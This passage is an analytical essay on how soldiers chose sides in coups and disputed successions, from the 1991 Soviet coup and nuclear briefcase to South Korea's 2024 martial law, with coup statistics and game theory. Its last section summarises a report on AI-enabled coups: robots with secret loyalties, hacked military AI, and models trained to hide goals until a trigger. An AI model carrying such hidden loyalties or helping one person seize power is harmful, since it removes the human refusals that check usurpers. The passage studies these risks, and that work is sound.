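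From 4:32 p.m. on August 18, the system would have treated Gorbachev's silence the same way as his death in an attack. Yazov and Moiseyev together could have outvoted the lawful president and given any order. Yazov could not have done this alone. He would have needed Moiseyev, whose loyalties are still unclear. The rule works best when the three holders are independent, but two of them ran the same ministry, so a plot that recruited one had a good chance of reaching the other.

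There is no sign that the plotters wanted to launch anything, and they probably would not have. But they could have shown hesitant generals and foreign governments that they controlled the arsenal. A rule requiring all three briefcases would have prevented this, but it would also have let the KGB disable the arsenal by cutting one telephone line.

### Tanks in Moscow

Soldiers were much more useful to the plotters than missiles. At 6 a.m. on August 19, Yazov told the military leadership that Yanaev was acting president and ordered the forces to higher readiness. According to Shaposhnikov's testimony, about 5,000 troops, more than 350 tanks and 270 armored vehicles reinforced the Moscow garrison. Yazov told the generals that he wanted no bloodshed, and his directive contained nothing about firing on civilians.

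Most units obeyed the order to raise readiness, partly because it required so little of them. Kobets recalled that nobody knew what the higher readiness was for. In Leningrad, General Samsonov worked with the mayor and refused to bring troops into the city. Some tank crews in Moscow joined the defense of the White House, and the KGB's Alpha unit, which was meant to lead an assault on it, did not attack. Pavel Grachev, the head of the airborne troops, had attended coup planning sessions on August 5 and 16, according to *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995). But he kept in touch with Yeltsin's side and later became Russia's defense minister. Three civilians died in a clash with armored vehicles. On August 21 senior officers pressed Yazov to withdraw the troops, and he agreed.

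Officers told these stories after they knew who had won, and many of them exaggerated their resistance. But the troops did what Yazov ordered and very little more. Shaposhnikov told the deputies that an order has to be carried out, but "it's another matter how to comply with it". An automated force would have needed a precise instruction about the White House, and Yazov may not have been willing to give one.

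Some officers also disobeyed in small ways. Gorbachev thanked Igor Skorodumov, a lieutenant at headquarters, for keeping coded messages from the coup despite orders to burn them, according to a Moscow radio report in JPRS (1991).

Kobets defended the officers who obeyed by saying that no law made the president supreme commander in peacetime. This seems to be wrong, since the 1990 constitutional amendments that created the Soviet presidency gave the president that title. Still, if the general who led the military's own inquiry did not know who was legally in command, lower-ranking officers probably did not know either.

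The inquiry distinguished between officers who had only carried out the readiness order and those who had organized meetings for the plotters or punished dissenters. Shaposhnikov removed commanders in the second group. He also required orders to move troops to have his signature, that of the chief of the General Staff, and approval from the president and parliament. But he would not let soldiers refuse illegal orders, because each would interpret the rule as he liked and "then there would be no army". He made commanders responsible for the legality of the orders they gave.

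### The handover on December 25

Gorbachev returned from Foros still in office but with little of his power. Senator Sam Nunn asked him in Moscow on September 2 about control of the nuclear weapons and "was not reassured", according to the National Security Archive (2021). Gorbachev then ordered a review of nuclear command and new safeguards against a takeover, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Asks New Safeguards on A-Arms Use* (1991) reported. The Soviet Union broke up before any new system could matter much. In December the leaders of the republics agreed to replace it with a loose Commonwealth of Independent States.

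Gorbachev resigned on December 25, and his briefcase went to Yeltsin that evening. The Moscow Times describes it as passing "directly" from one to the other. In the usual account, however, Yeltsin was angry about Gorbachev's farewell speech and refused to come to Gorbachev's office, so Shaposhnikov collected the briefcase for him.

Gorbachev was president of the Soviet Union and Yeltsin was president of Russia, so they did not hold the same office in succession, as American presidents do. Yeltsin's right to command the Soviet arsenal came from an agreement among the republics' leaders, not from his election. Shaposhnikov and the officers with the briefcase accepted that agreement, but a machine instructed to obey the Soviet president would have had no one to obey after Gorbachev resigned.

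### Whose oath in Ukraine

Yeltsin now had the briefcase, but many of the weapons were in other countries. Ukraine alone had about 1,900 strategic warheads, for 176 long-range missiles and several dozen bombers. On December 30, 1991, the Commonwealth's leaders agreed that Russia's president would decide on any nuclear use with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The forces would answer to a joint command in Moscow under Shaposhnikov.

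In January 1992 Ukraine began asking the troops on its territory to swear loyalty to Ukraine. The nuclear units were supposed to be exempt, but they were stationed on Ukrainian bases and many of their officers had families there. In February the commander of a heavy bomber division at Uzyn, south of Kyiv, took the Ukrainian oath. Moscow dismissed him, and Kyiv rejected the dismissal. Each had a plausible claim to decide whether he kept his post.

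The oath could change whose orders a pilot, guard or technician followed, but the General Staff in Moscow still had the missiles' launch codes. Ukrainian troops could surround a base and stop anyone from removing warheads, and Ukrainian engineers might eventually have replaced the controls, but Kyiv could not launch the missiles. It also had no known technical means of enforcing its right to refuse consent to a launch. If Blair's description of remote launch applied to the silos in Ukraine, Moscow could have fired the missiles even if every crew member had sworn loyalty to Kyiv.

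A drone force could be divided in the same way, with its hangars in one state and the keys used to sign its orders in another. Ukraine resolved the split by agreeing in 1994 to give up its nuclear weapons, and the last warheads left for Russia in June 1996.

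## How armies chose sides in coups and between rival governments

Few people ever handle nuclear orders, and most disputes over command have depended on ordinary soldiers and police, who had hours to decide whether to block a road, break into a building or shoot. Six disputes between 1981 and 2024 cover many of the forms such a dispute can take. In Spain and Turkey, officers rebelled against elected governments. Russia, The Gambia and Venezuela each had two men who claimed to be president. In South Korea, a lawful president sent troops against the legislature. This is the best documented recent attempt at a self-coup because so many officers have since testified about it.

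### Officers against the government in Spain and Turkey

At 6:23 p.m. on February 23, 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 members of the Civil Guard, Spain's militarized police, into parliament and took the deputies and the cabinet hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets and declared military rule in his region. The plotters told other officers that King Juan Carlos supported them. The claim was believable because one of the plotters, General Alfonso Armada, had long run the king's household, and the constitution gives the king supreme command of the armed forces.

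Officers could also check with the palace. General José Juste, who commanded an armored division near Madrid, called and asked for Armada. The king's secretary told him that Armada was not there and was not expected, and Juste held back most of his division. The king spent the evening on the phone with the regional commanders. At about 1:15 a.m. he appeared on television in uniform and said that the Crown would not tolerate an attempt to interrupt democracy by force. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around noon.

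The plotters had claimed to act for the king, so he could do them great damage by denying it. But his legal position was weaker than it looked, because the Spanish constitution requires a minister's signature on a king's official acts, and the ministers were hostages. A machine that checked for that signature would have ignored his orders, while one that didn't would also have obeyed him if he had joined the plot.

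The plotters of Turkey's attempted coup on July 15, 2016 gave orders in the name of the army's leadership. They took the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, hostage, sent out messages under the General Staff's authority and forced a state television newsreader to announce that the armed forces had taken power. Their units closed a bridge over the Bosphorus, and their pilots bombed parliament. Many conscripts and cadets later said their officers had told them it was an exercise or a terrorist alert. Some were probably lying, but a private had little means of checking whether his officers were telling the truth.

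Soon after midnight President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan made a video call to a television presenter, who held her phone up to the camera while he urged people to go into the streets. General Ümit Dündar, the army commander in Istanbul, denounced the coup on television. The coup had failed by the next day, and about 250 people had died, not counting the plotters. The General Staff later put the number of soldiers involved at 8,651, about 1.5% of the armed forces, though it had good reason to keep the figure low.

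### Two presidents in Russia, The Gambia and Venezuela

On September 21, 1993, President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament by decree. Under the constitution then in force, a president who used his powers to dissolve an elected body lost those powers immediately. The Constitutional Court ruled within hours that the decree was unconstitutional and gave grounds for removing him. Parliament swore in Vice President Alexander Rutskoi, who named his own defense minister. Yeltsin could point to his election in 1991 and to a referendum that April in which most voters had expressed confidence in him, but Rutskoi had the better claim under the constitution's text, and software that applied it literally would have switched to obeying him.

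In 1993, the Russian army tried for nearly two weeks to stay out of the standoff between President Boris Yeltsin and the parliament, which had named Alexander Rutskoi president in his place. On October 3 Rutskoi's supporters stormed the mayor's office and attacked the television center, and that night Yeltsin went to the defense ministry to get troops moving. The defense minister, Pavel Grachev, had dealt with both sides in the Soviet coup of 1991. He reportedly wanted a written order before he would use tanks in Moscow, and Yeltsin's own memoir describes sending him one. Tanks shelled the parliament building the next morning. The Alpha unit balked at storming it and helped arrange a surrender instead. The official death toll was 147.

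A written order protects an officer by letting him prove later who told him to act, but it could not show whether Yeltsin was still president.

In The Gambia, President Yahya Jammeh lost the December 2016 election to Adama Barrow and conceded on television. A week later he withdrew the concession, citing the electoral commission's corrected count, although Barrow still led in it. Jammeh wanted the Supreme Court to decide, but it had too few judges to sit. The National Assembly extended his term by 90 days. The army chief, General Ousman Badjie, first offered Barrow his support, then returned to Jammeh. Later, with troops from neighboring countries at the border, he said his soldiers would not fight over a political dispute. Barrow took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal on January 19, and West African troops entered the country that day. Badjie recognized him on January 20, and Jammeh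 flew into exile on January 21.

Venezuela's dispute over the presidency lasted much longer. In January 2019 Nicolás Maduro began a second term after an election that most of the opposition had boycotted. The National Assembly treated the election as void and the presidency as vacant. Its leader, Juan Guaidó, declared himself interim president under article 233 of the constitution, which gives the job to the Assembly's head if a president-elect becomes permanently unavailable before taking office. More than 50 governments recognized him, and a London case over Venezuela's gold later depended on which man the British government recognized. The Supreme Court and the senior generals stayed with Maduro.

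Guaidó's side offered soldiers an amnesty. Hundreds crossed into Colombia, but most were junior and they brought no units. On April 30, 2019, Guaidó stood near a Caracas air base with a few dozen soldiers and called on the rest to join him, but very few did. The opposition dissolved his interim government around the end of 2022, and Maduro stayed in power until American forces captured him in January 2026.

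### South Korea's president and his orders

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024. Nobody disputed that he was president and commander-in-chief. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but the country faced neither. Yoon was in a deadlock with the opposition majority in the National Assembly, which had introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials and was cutting his budget.

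The constitution also requires the president to lift martial law if more than half of the Assembly's 300 members vote to end it. The opposition had enough votes, but its members had to reach the chamber before troops or police could stop them.

CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea* reports that Proclamation No. 1, which took effect at 11 p.m., banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. That part of the decree was void because martial law in South Korea does not extend to the Assembly, but it looked official. The police read it and then shut everyone out of the Assembly, including lawmakers, as 최 (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*, reports from a later judgment. Some members climbed over the fence to get in.

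Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Army Special Warfare Command, testified that Yoon called him on a secure line and told him to "drag out the people inside", The Korea Times (2025) reported. Yoon denied ordering the removal of lawmakers when a judge asked him directly, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025). The defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had another explanation. He said the order was to bring out *yowon*, agents, and not *uiwon*, lawmakers. Kwak replied that there were no agents in the main building to bring out, in Asia Business Daily's *Pull out 'agents,' not 'members'?*

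Other officers support Kwak's account. One of his brigade commanders, Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, testified that Kwak called him between 12:50 and 1:00 a.m. and passed on the president's instruction to break down the door, drag out the lawmakers and cut the electricity if necessary (Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). An officer named Oh in the Capital Defense Command overheard several calls from Yoon to its commander, Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo. Oh said Yoon told Lee that the troops should shoot their way through the door if they had to (Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*). He added that he had at first believed the president was acting legally.

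All these men had a reason to blame their superiors, but they served in two separate commands, and Kwak's account incriminated him as well. The Constitutional Court accepted the substance of his account in its unanimous ruling of April 4, 2025, which removed Yoon from office. It found that Yoon had told commanders to break down the door and pull people out because the Assembly did not yet have a quorum (Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*).

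### How soldiers slowed the operation

The special forces came by helicopter and needed clearance to fly over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times, starting at 10:46 p.m., because the crews would not explain clearly why they were coming. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, puts the delay at 40 minutes, but Kang and Kim (2026), in *On the day martial law was declared*, reconstruct the flights from the radio transcript and put it at about 12 minutes, from 10:59 to 11:11. Won may be counting from the first request, before the helicopters were in the air, but the two accounts still don't fully agree. According to Won, the troops landed at about 11:40, more than an hour after the declaration of martial law.

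The helicopters then went back for more soldiers. "Are they still not boarding?" one pilot asked at the base, and a crew member replied that the men hadn't even approached yet. The helicopter landed at the Assembly at 1:14 a.m. and left about three minutes later as reporters approached. The soldiers may have been stalling, but the transcript also shows confusion, such as a crew that had forgotten its flight log.

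Military lawyers also objected. When the Defense Counterintelligence Command ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, the command's legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six of her colleagues said the seizure would be unconstitutional, Won writes. Soldiers entered the commission's building, took duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system, but nobody removed a server. A member of the Assembly said this was because soldiers in effect refused their orders, and described a counterintelligence officer who turned back at a highway rest stop (The Korea Times (2024)).

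Other soldiers obeyed, including men of the 707th Special Missions Group, who broke the Assembly's windows and cut off power to the building. Nobody fired at the crowd, partly because generals who were taking part in the insurrection had limited their troops' use of weapons. Lee Jin-woo had told his men to go unarmed, and Park An-su, the martial law commander, forbade the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds.

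Colonel Kim's refusal would be the easiest of these acts to reproduce in software, because he was applying a rule that aircraft must state their purpose. But a program would accept a false purpose if it were well worded, and Yoon's staff could have written one.

### After the Assembly voted

At about 1:02 a.m. the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Only 18 of the 108 lawmakers from Yoon's party took part, according to The Korea Times' *Main opposition welcomes Daegu mayor's acquittal in martial law case* (2026). The troops withdrew soon afterwards, but Yoon did not lift martial law for about another three hours.

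Meanwhile, some people were considering another attempt. Park told the Assembly that Yoon visited the martial law command post after the vote (The Korea Times, 2024). Oh testified that Yoon told Lee to keep trying to get in even if the motion passed, since Yoon could declare martial law two or three more times. An operations officer said he received an order at about 2 a.m. to check how many more soldiers were available. Park denied looking for reinforcements, one of several contradictions in testimony reported in Asia Business Daily's *Generals Involved in Martial Law Whose Testimonies Contradict Each Other*.

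After the Assembly voted to lift martial law, Yoon remained commander-in-chief until it impeached him on December 14, so the soldiers who left were treating one operation as over rather than changing commanders. An automated force's authority record, if accurate, would have listed Yoon at the top both before and after the vote, and his orders would have been authentic and authorized. Its builders could have stopped it only with a rule about the content of orders, such as never entering parliament against its members' will, or with an instruction to end martial law operations when the Assembly votes to lift martial law.

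Presidents do not always accept a legislature's vote to lift martial law. In 1952 a South Korean president ignored such a demand from the Assembly, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*.

### The judgments so far

On February 19, 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judges rejected his argument that the opposition had paralyzed the government. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026), they wrote, "One cannot steal a candle simply because one intends to read the Bible." Yoon appealed, and prosecutors are again seeking the death penalty. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports that the verdict is due on January 26, 2027.

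In September judges also sentenced five commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison. Kwak, who had cooperated from the start, received the shortest term (The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026)). The judges gave Lee Jin-woo credit because his men had used no direct force, but they attributed this largely to field officers' half-hearted performance and citizens' resistance, and sentenced him to 15 years. In August the commander of the 707th had received 12 years, and Lee Sang-hyun, who had testified about Kwak's call, had received ten (The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026)).

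The courts have looked closely at what each defendant knew. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* notes that, in the February judgment, the court acquitted a retired colonel and a police official for lack of evidence that they understood and shared Yoon's purpose. In a separate case about Yoon's conduct around the decree and his arrest, the Seoul High Court ruled that public officials need not follow unlawful instructions (The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*). That ruling concerned an order to write misleading press guidance, but soldiers' lawyers will surely consider it in their cases too.

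In the latest judgment, on December 4, 2026, the Seoul High Court reduced Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 over drone flights into North Korea that were meant to provoke it and give him a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Soldiers at the Assembly could see lawmakers and citizens in front of them, but a drone's crew or software would have had only a flight path over an enemy country, which would not have suggested an attack on parliament.

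### Colonel Cho at the bridge

The best-known refusal of the night is now the subject of a criminal trial. Colonel Cho Seong-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that Lee Jin-woo ordered him to remove lawmakers. Cho said he objected and told the units following him not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly. The defense ministry gave Cho a medal in September 2025. A special prosecutor decided not to charge him because his response had been passive or amounted to a refusal.

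A second special prosecutor disagreed and indicted Cho in August 2026 (Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*). Investigators believe that Cho had sent two battalions towards the Assembly and told the units at the bridge to leave their guns in the vehicles, take batons and remove people from the building. He cancelled these orders at around 1 a.m., according to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*. The Assembly voted at 1:02. Cho took a serious risk if he cancelled the orders before the vote, but prosecutors suspect that he did so afterwards, in response to it.

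Cho denies all the charges. At his first hearing, on November 12, the presiding judge asked why he thought citizens were blocking the Assembly's doors. His lawyers answered that at that point it had been hard to tell which part of Lee's instructions was unlawful (OhmyNews' *'내란 가담 안했다'는 조성현에게 재판장이 건넨 질문*).

### The six cases compared

| Case | Claimants and what each could show | Orders to the troops | What they did | Duration | What decided it |
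|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1981 | An elected government, held hostage, and the king, supreme commander under the constitution; plotters with a false claim of royal support | Impose military rule in the king's name | Tanks came out in Valencia; most other units stayed in barracks | 18 hours | The king's calls and broadcast |
| Russia, 1993 | Yeltsin: election and referendum; Rutskoi: the constitution's text, parliament and the Constitutional Court | Each side demanded support | Stayed out, then shelled parliament for Yeltsin | 13 days | Yeltsin's hold on the ministries, and a few tanks |
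| Turkey, 2016 | Erdoğan: election; plotters: only the General Staff's name | An exercise, a terrorist alert or a takeover | A small minority fought for the coup | Under a day | Loyal commanders, crowds and Erdoğan's call |
| The Gambia, 2016–17 | Barrow: the electoral commission's result; Jammeh: an extension voted by the Assembly | Support Barrow, then Jammeh, then neither | Almost nothing | Six weeks | West African troops |
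| Venezuela, 2019 | Maduro: a disputed election and the Supreme Court; Guaidó: the National Assembly and article 233 | Maduro: defend the government; Guaidó: change sides | Nearly all stayed with Maduro | Nearly four years | The generals' loyalty |
| South Korea, 2024 | Yoon: undisputed office; the Assembly: the power to end martial law | Seal the Assembly and remove its members | Arrived late, entered, then left after the vote | Six hours | The vote, crowds and slow obedience |

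### Waiting to see who would win

Armies often waited until they could guess the winner. Gambia's army chief, Ousman Badjie, did so almost openly in the 2016–17 crisis, and Russia's generals kept out of the 1993 dispute between Yeltsin and parliament until Yeltsin came to them in person. Waiting helps whoever is already in power, though it can look neutral. Adama Barrow had won Gambia's election, but he had to take his oath in Senegal because the defeated president, Yahya Jammeh, refused to leave.

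South Korea fits badly with the idea that officers wait to see who will win before they choose a side. Colonel Kim refused the helicopters less than 20 minutes after the declaration, when nobody could know how the night would end, and the military lawyers objected while their own commander was pushing for the seizure. In Turkey, Dündar also took sides while jets were still in the air. These officers appear to have acted on professional rules or on loyalty. If the prosecutors are right about Cho, however, he was waiting to see who would win.

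Programming an automated force to side with the likely winner would be a serious mistake. If it were programmed to identify the winner by signs such as who controls the ministries, a usurper could gain its support by seizing the ministries.

### A quick answer from a visible body

Legal authority to command carried the most weight when a publicly visible institution quickly announced who held it. The Korean Assembly voted on live television after about two and a half hours. The Spanish king took seven hours to appear on television, but he telephoned the generals much sooner. The Gambian court could not sit, and the dispute lasted until foreign troops arrived.

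The Russian Constitutional Court also ruled within hours, but it ruled against Yeltsin and he still won. Its chairman had condemned Yeltsin on television that March, so Yeltsin's supporters did not regard the court as neutral. Yeltsin also controlled the ministries that paid and supplied the army. In Venezuela, as in Côte d'Ivoire, official bodies contradicted each other, and soldiers could cite whichever they preferred. A fast ruling seems to help most when no other institution contradicts it and the generals don't already depend on the side it rules against.

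### Slow and partial obedience

Few soldiers in these cases refused an order outright. Far more arrived late, asked for written orders, stood about or did as little as they could. South Korea's Constitutional Court credited citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police with giving the National Assembly time to vote to lift martial law in 2024. The reluctance of Russia's Alpha unit to storm the parliament building in 1993 probably saved lives.

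Slow obedience has to be widespread to prevent an attack, because a few willing people can carry one out. Turkish pilots bombed their own parliament in 2016 although the great majority of the armed forces took no part in the coup. Grachev needed only a handful of tanks to shell the Russian parliament in 1993. With automation, a claimant would need even fewer willing people.

Slow obedience can also hurt the rightful side. If the Gambian army had promptly obeyed the winner of the election, the country would have avoided six weeks of crisis and a foreign intervention.

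### Which coups become famous, and who tells the story

These six famous cases are not a fair sample, and they probably exaggerate how often soldiers resist. People write more about coups that collapse overnight than about armies that simply obey. In Peru in 1992, for example, soldiers closed Congress for President Alberto Fujimori, who stayed in power for eight more years, and few people outside Peru have asked what the junior officers thought.

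Participants also exaggerate, because the winners decide who gets a medal and who goes to prison. Won's October 2025 article listed the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, among the officials who objected, because he did not carry out the order to arrest lawmakers. Four months later, a court sentenced him to 12 years in prison for his part in the insurrection, including the blockade of the Assembly. Both accounts may be accurate, since he could have blockaded the Assembly and still refused to arrest lawmakers.

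## What coup statistics and theory predict for forces without soldiers

A count of all coups avoids some of these biases. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They count an attempt when soldiers or other members of the state elite openly and illegally try to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet plot of August 1991 counts as a failure.

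The two political scientists drew 2,141 possible coups from 14 earlier lists and searched newspapers and other records to check the doubtful ones. They rejected about 810 entries. Some were rebel offensives, and for others they found no evidence that anything had happened. They also left out plots and rumors, because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression.

The count also excludes 52 self-coups, because the leader stays in office. By this definition, it would include Turkey in 2016 but not South Korea in 2024. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of how leaders lose power, but a president who turns an automated force on the legislature would be attempting a self-coup, so the success rate of one half does not apply to that case.

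Nearly 70% of the attempts took place in Africa and the Americas. Europe had 12, of which four succeeded. Attempts have become much rarer since the 1960s, while the success rate has stayed near one half. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, but even if each attempt had a one-half chance of success, at least 12 would succeed about one time in eight.

By October 2024 the list had grown to 491 attempts, 245 of them successful. On August 29, 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and announced that larger updates would soon bring "substantial revisions". A separate count, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Excluding the conspiracies, 54% succeeded.

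### A coup as a coordination game

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh tries to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. An officer can hardly tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and backing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains. He also doesn't want to fight his own army. So he tries to join the side he expects the other officers to join, and they make the same guess about him.

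To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an officer loses 10 points for ending up on the losing side and gains 2 for being on the side he prefers. If he prefers the government and thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, he can expect −10(1 − *p*) points from joining the coup and 2 − 10*p* from resisting it. Joining is better if *p* is above 60%. For an officer who prefers the plotters, joining is better if *p* is above 40%. If both officers think the chance of success is 70%, they both join, although they prefer different sides.

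Plotters therefore have to persuade officers that the coup has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. A broadcast is ideal for this because every officer hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this point to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. Singh thinks plotters should announce that they have won and that the important commanders are with them, rather than argue that their cause is just. The announcement may become true once enough people believe it.

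Singh also finds that coups succeed more often the higher the rank of their leaders, as War on the Rocks reports. He attributes this to generals' connections and control over information, which let them make victory look certain. The pattern is well supported, and later research that separates senior officers from junior ones also finds it. But it doesn't prove his explanation, because generals also command more troops than captains and may be better at judging when to attempt a coup.

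When a coordination game has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody joins and one in which nobody does, the theory doesn't predict which will happen. Economists get around this with a global game, in which each player has a slightly different and imperfect impression of the government's strength. This uncertainty can leave a single prediction. Baker (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, turns the idea into a model that researchers can fit to coup records. The model separates whether an overthrow is feasible from whether the people involved want one.

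### Grievances and interests

The rival view is that soldiers overthrow governments for gain or because of grievances such as low pay, blocked promotions or the exclusion of their ethnic group. In the example above, an officer who valued his preferred side at more than 10 points would stick to it whatever he expected the others to do. If most officers are like that, a clever broadcast won't save a coup they oppose.

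It is hard to test the two views against each other, because researchers can look up an army's budget but not what its officers believed during a coup. They also have many suspected causes to consider, and Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) counted about a hundred in the literature in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*. Some government policies have opposing effects. According to *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, generous spending on the army should make it less willing to overthrow the leader but more capable of doing so.

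The most useful evidence comes from counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up presidential guards, militarized police or militias outside the regular army. If coordination matters most, a second force should protect the ruler mainly by making it harder for plotters to bring everyone together. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested this with data on security forces in many countries over time and 16 case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, but primarily because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. A presidential guard, for instance, can expect the new rulers to disband it.

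This supports the explanation based on interests, at least for the forces closest to the ruler. Singh's explanation probably still holds in the same coup for most of the army, whose officers have less at stake than the presidential guard and wait to see who is winning.

Counterbalancing has its own dangers. In her later book on the subject, discussed in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin warns that regular soldiers may resent the new force enough to attempt a coup, and that two forces with reasons to fight can turn a failed coup into a civil war.

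A ruler could use an automated force as a counterweight, and regular soldiers would probably resent it at least as much as they resent a human one. But De Bruin's main explanation for why human guards resist coups is that they would lose their jobs if the government fell, and this doesn't apply to drones. Drones would resist a coup only if their builders had programmed them to and the plotters had not obtained the key that controls them. Her results for human guards are therefore weak evidence about how well automated ones would protect a ruler.

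### Ten brigades and one key

Suppose a country has ten equally strong brigades, and whoever controls six wins. If all ten have human commanders, a president who wants to stay in office illegally has to win over six. Now suppose four are automated and obey orders signed with a single key, which the president holds. He then has to win over only two of the other six, while his opponent, say the lawful winner of the election, needs all six.

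The table shows the president's chance of getting six brigades if each human commander decides independently.

| Chance that each human commander joins him | All ten brigades human | Four automated, six human |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 0.01% | 11% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 34% |
| 50% | 38% | 89% |

The second row is the most worrying because the president still wins a third of the time when four commanders in five oppose him. His opponent's chance of winning falls from 97% to 26%. In the remaining 39% of cases, exactly one commander joins the president, so each side has five brigades and neither can win quickly.

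The assumption that commanders choose independently is unrealistic, and badly wrong if Singh is right, because commanders watch one another. If they all always made the same choice, the four automated brigades would not by themselves change the president's chances, since he would get either all six human brigades or none, and with none he would lose six to four. But the commanders would know before choosing that he already had four brigades and needed only two more, whereas plotters in an ordinary coup have to bluff about their early support. A commander who cared mainly about being on the winning side would therefore have good reason to join the president.

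All of this works just as well for a rightful president facing a military plot, who could hold off the plotters with the key and two loyal brigades. But the key makes its holder's identity matter far more. If the plotters destroyed the four automated brigades, the president would lose them, but if they stole the key, they would also gain four brigades themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise argues that cyberattacks on automated armies can give the attacker control of the weapons, whereas most other attacks only destroy them.

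Real armies also don't divide into ten equal brigades. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) models a coup as a contest that depends on arms, command and proximity, in which extra numbers alone add nothing. In that model, one automated brigade next to the parliament might affect the outcome more than five human brigades on the border.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take this reasoning much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse. If AI systems and robots could do all this work and were loyal to one person, that person could seize power without anyone's help.

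The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and about robots that can fully replace soldiers. According to the report, many researchers and industry leaders consider such AI plausible within five or ten years. The report predicts that military competition will push governments into using it before they have settled whom it should obey, especially in a crisis.

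They describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI, most of them illustrated with a short fictional scenario:

- **Flawed command structure.** During a confrontation with a rival power, an army buys robots in a hurry. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law but never settle which comes first, so in some situations they carry out his illegal orders.
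- **Secret loyalty.** Nathan Reeves, the head of a government AI project, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. They build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including the army's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.
- **Hacking.** A president and a few senior officials have sole access to the best hacking AI. When the legislature opposes him, he breaks into his own army's robots, disables some of them and imposes martial law with the rest.
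- **Secret build-up.** The government tries to break up an enormously rich AI company. Its chief executive has his robot workforce build thousands of tiny drones, which kill or disable key officials.

The first scenario most resembles real disputes over command. It requires no conspiracy and no exotic technology other than the robots. A president who legally holds office presses for obedience, as presidents ordinarily do, and the engineers leave a conflict between two instructions unresolved.

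In another of the report's scenarios, which doesn't need robots, most officers in an army rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. Plotters hack the system and use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. They are doing what Singh calls "making a fact", but through an AI system instead of a radio station. This may be the first of these dangers to arise, because it requires only that soldiers trust the same system.

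A plotter would not have to wait until the whole army was automated. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, as the paper notes, where the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Turkey's plotters could not do that in 2016. So until nearly every soldier has been replaced, a coup with robots would still depend partly on what the remaining soldiers believed and wanted.

The parts of the argument differ greatly in how much evidence supports them:

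| Step | Evidence | Measured or extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters need other soldiers to join them or stand aside | Case histories and Singh's findings on rank | Observed many times, though nobody has measured how often refusals alone stop a coup |
| An armed force outside the regular army makes coup attempts less likely to succeed | De Bruin's data and case studies | Measured, but only for human forces |
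| Robots will replace most soldiers | Trends in AI and military competition | Extrapolated |
| Those robots will obey one person even against the law | Leaders' incentives and the difficulty of writing good rules | Extrapolated |
| AI systems can hide a loyalty from their testers | Researchers have trained AI models to conceal a goal until a trigger appears | Demonstrated in experiments; extrapolated to whole armies |
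| One person could then take over a country alone | Fictional scenarios | Extrapolated |

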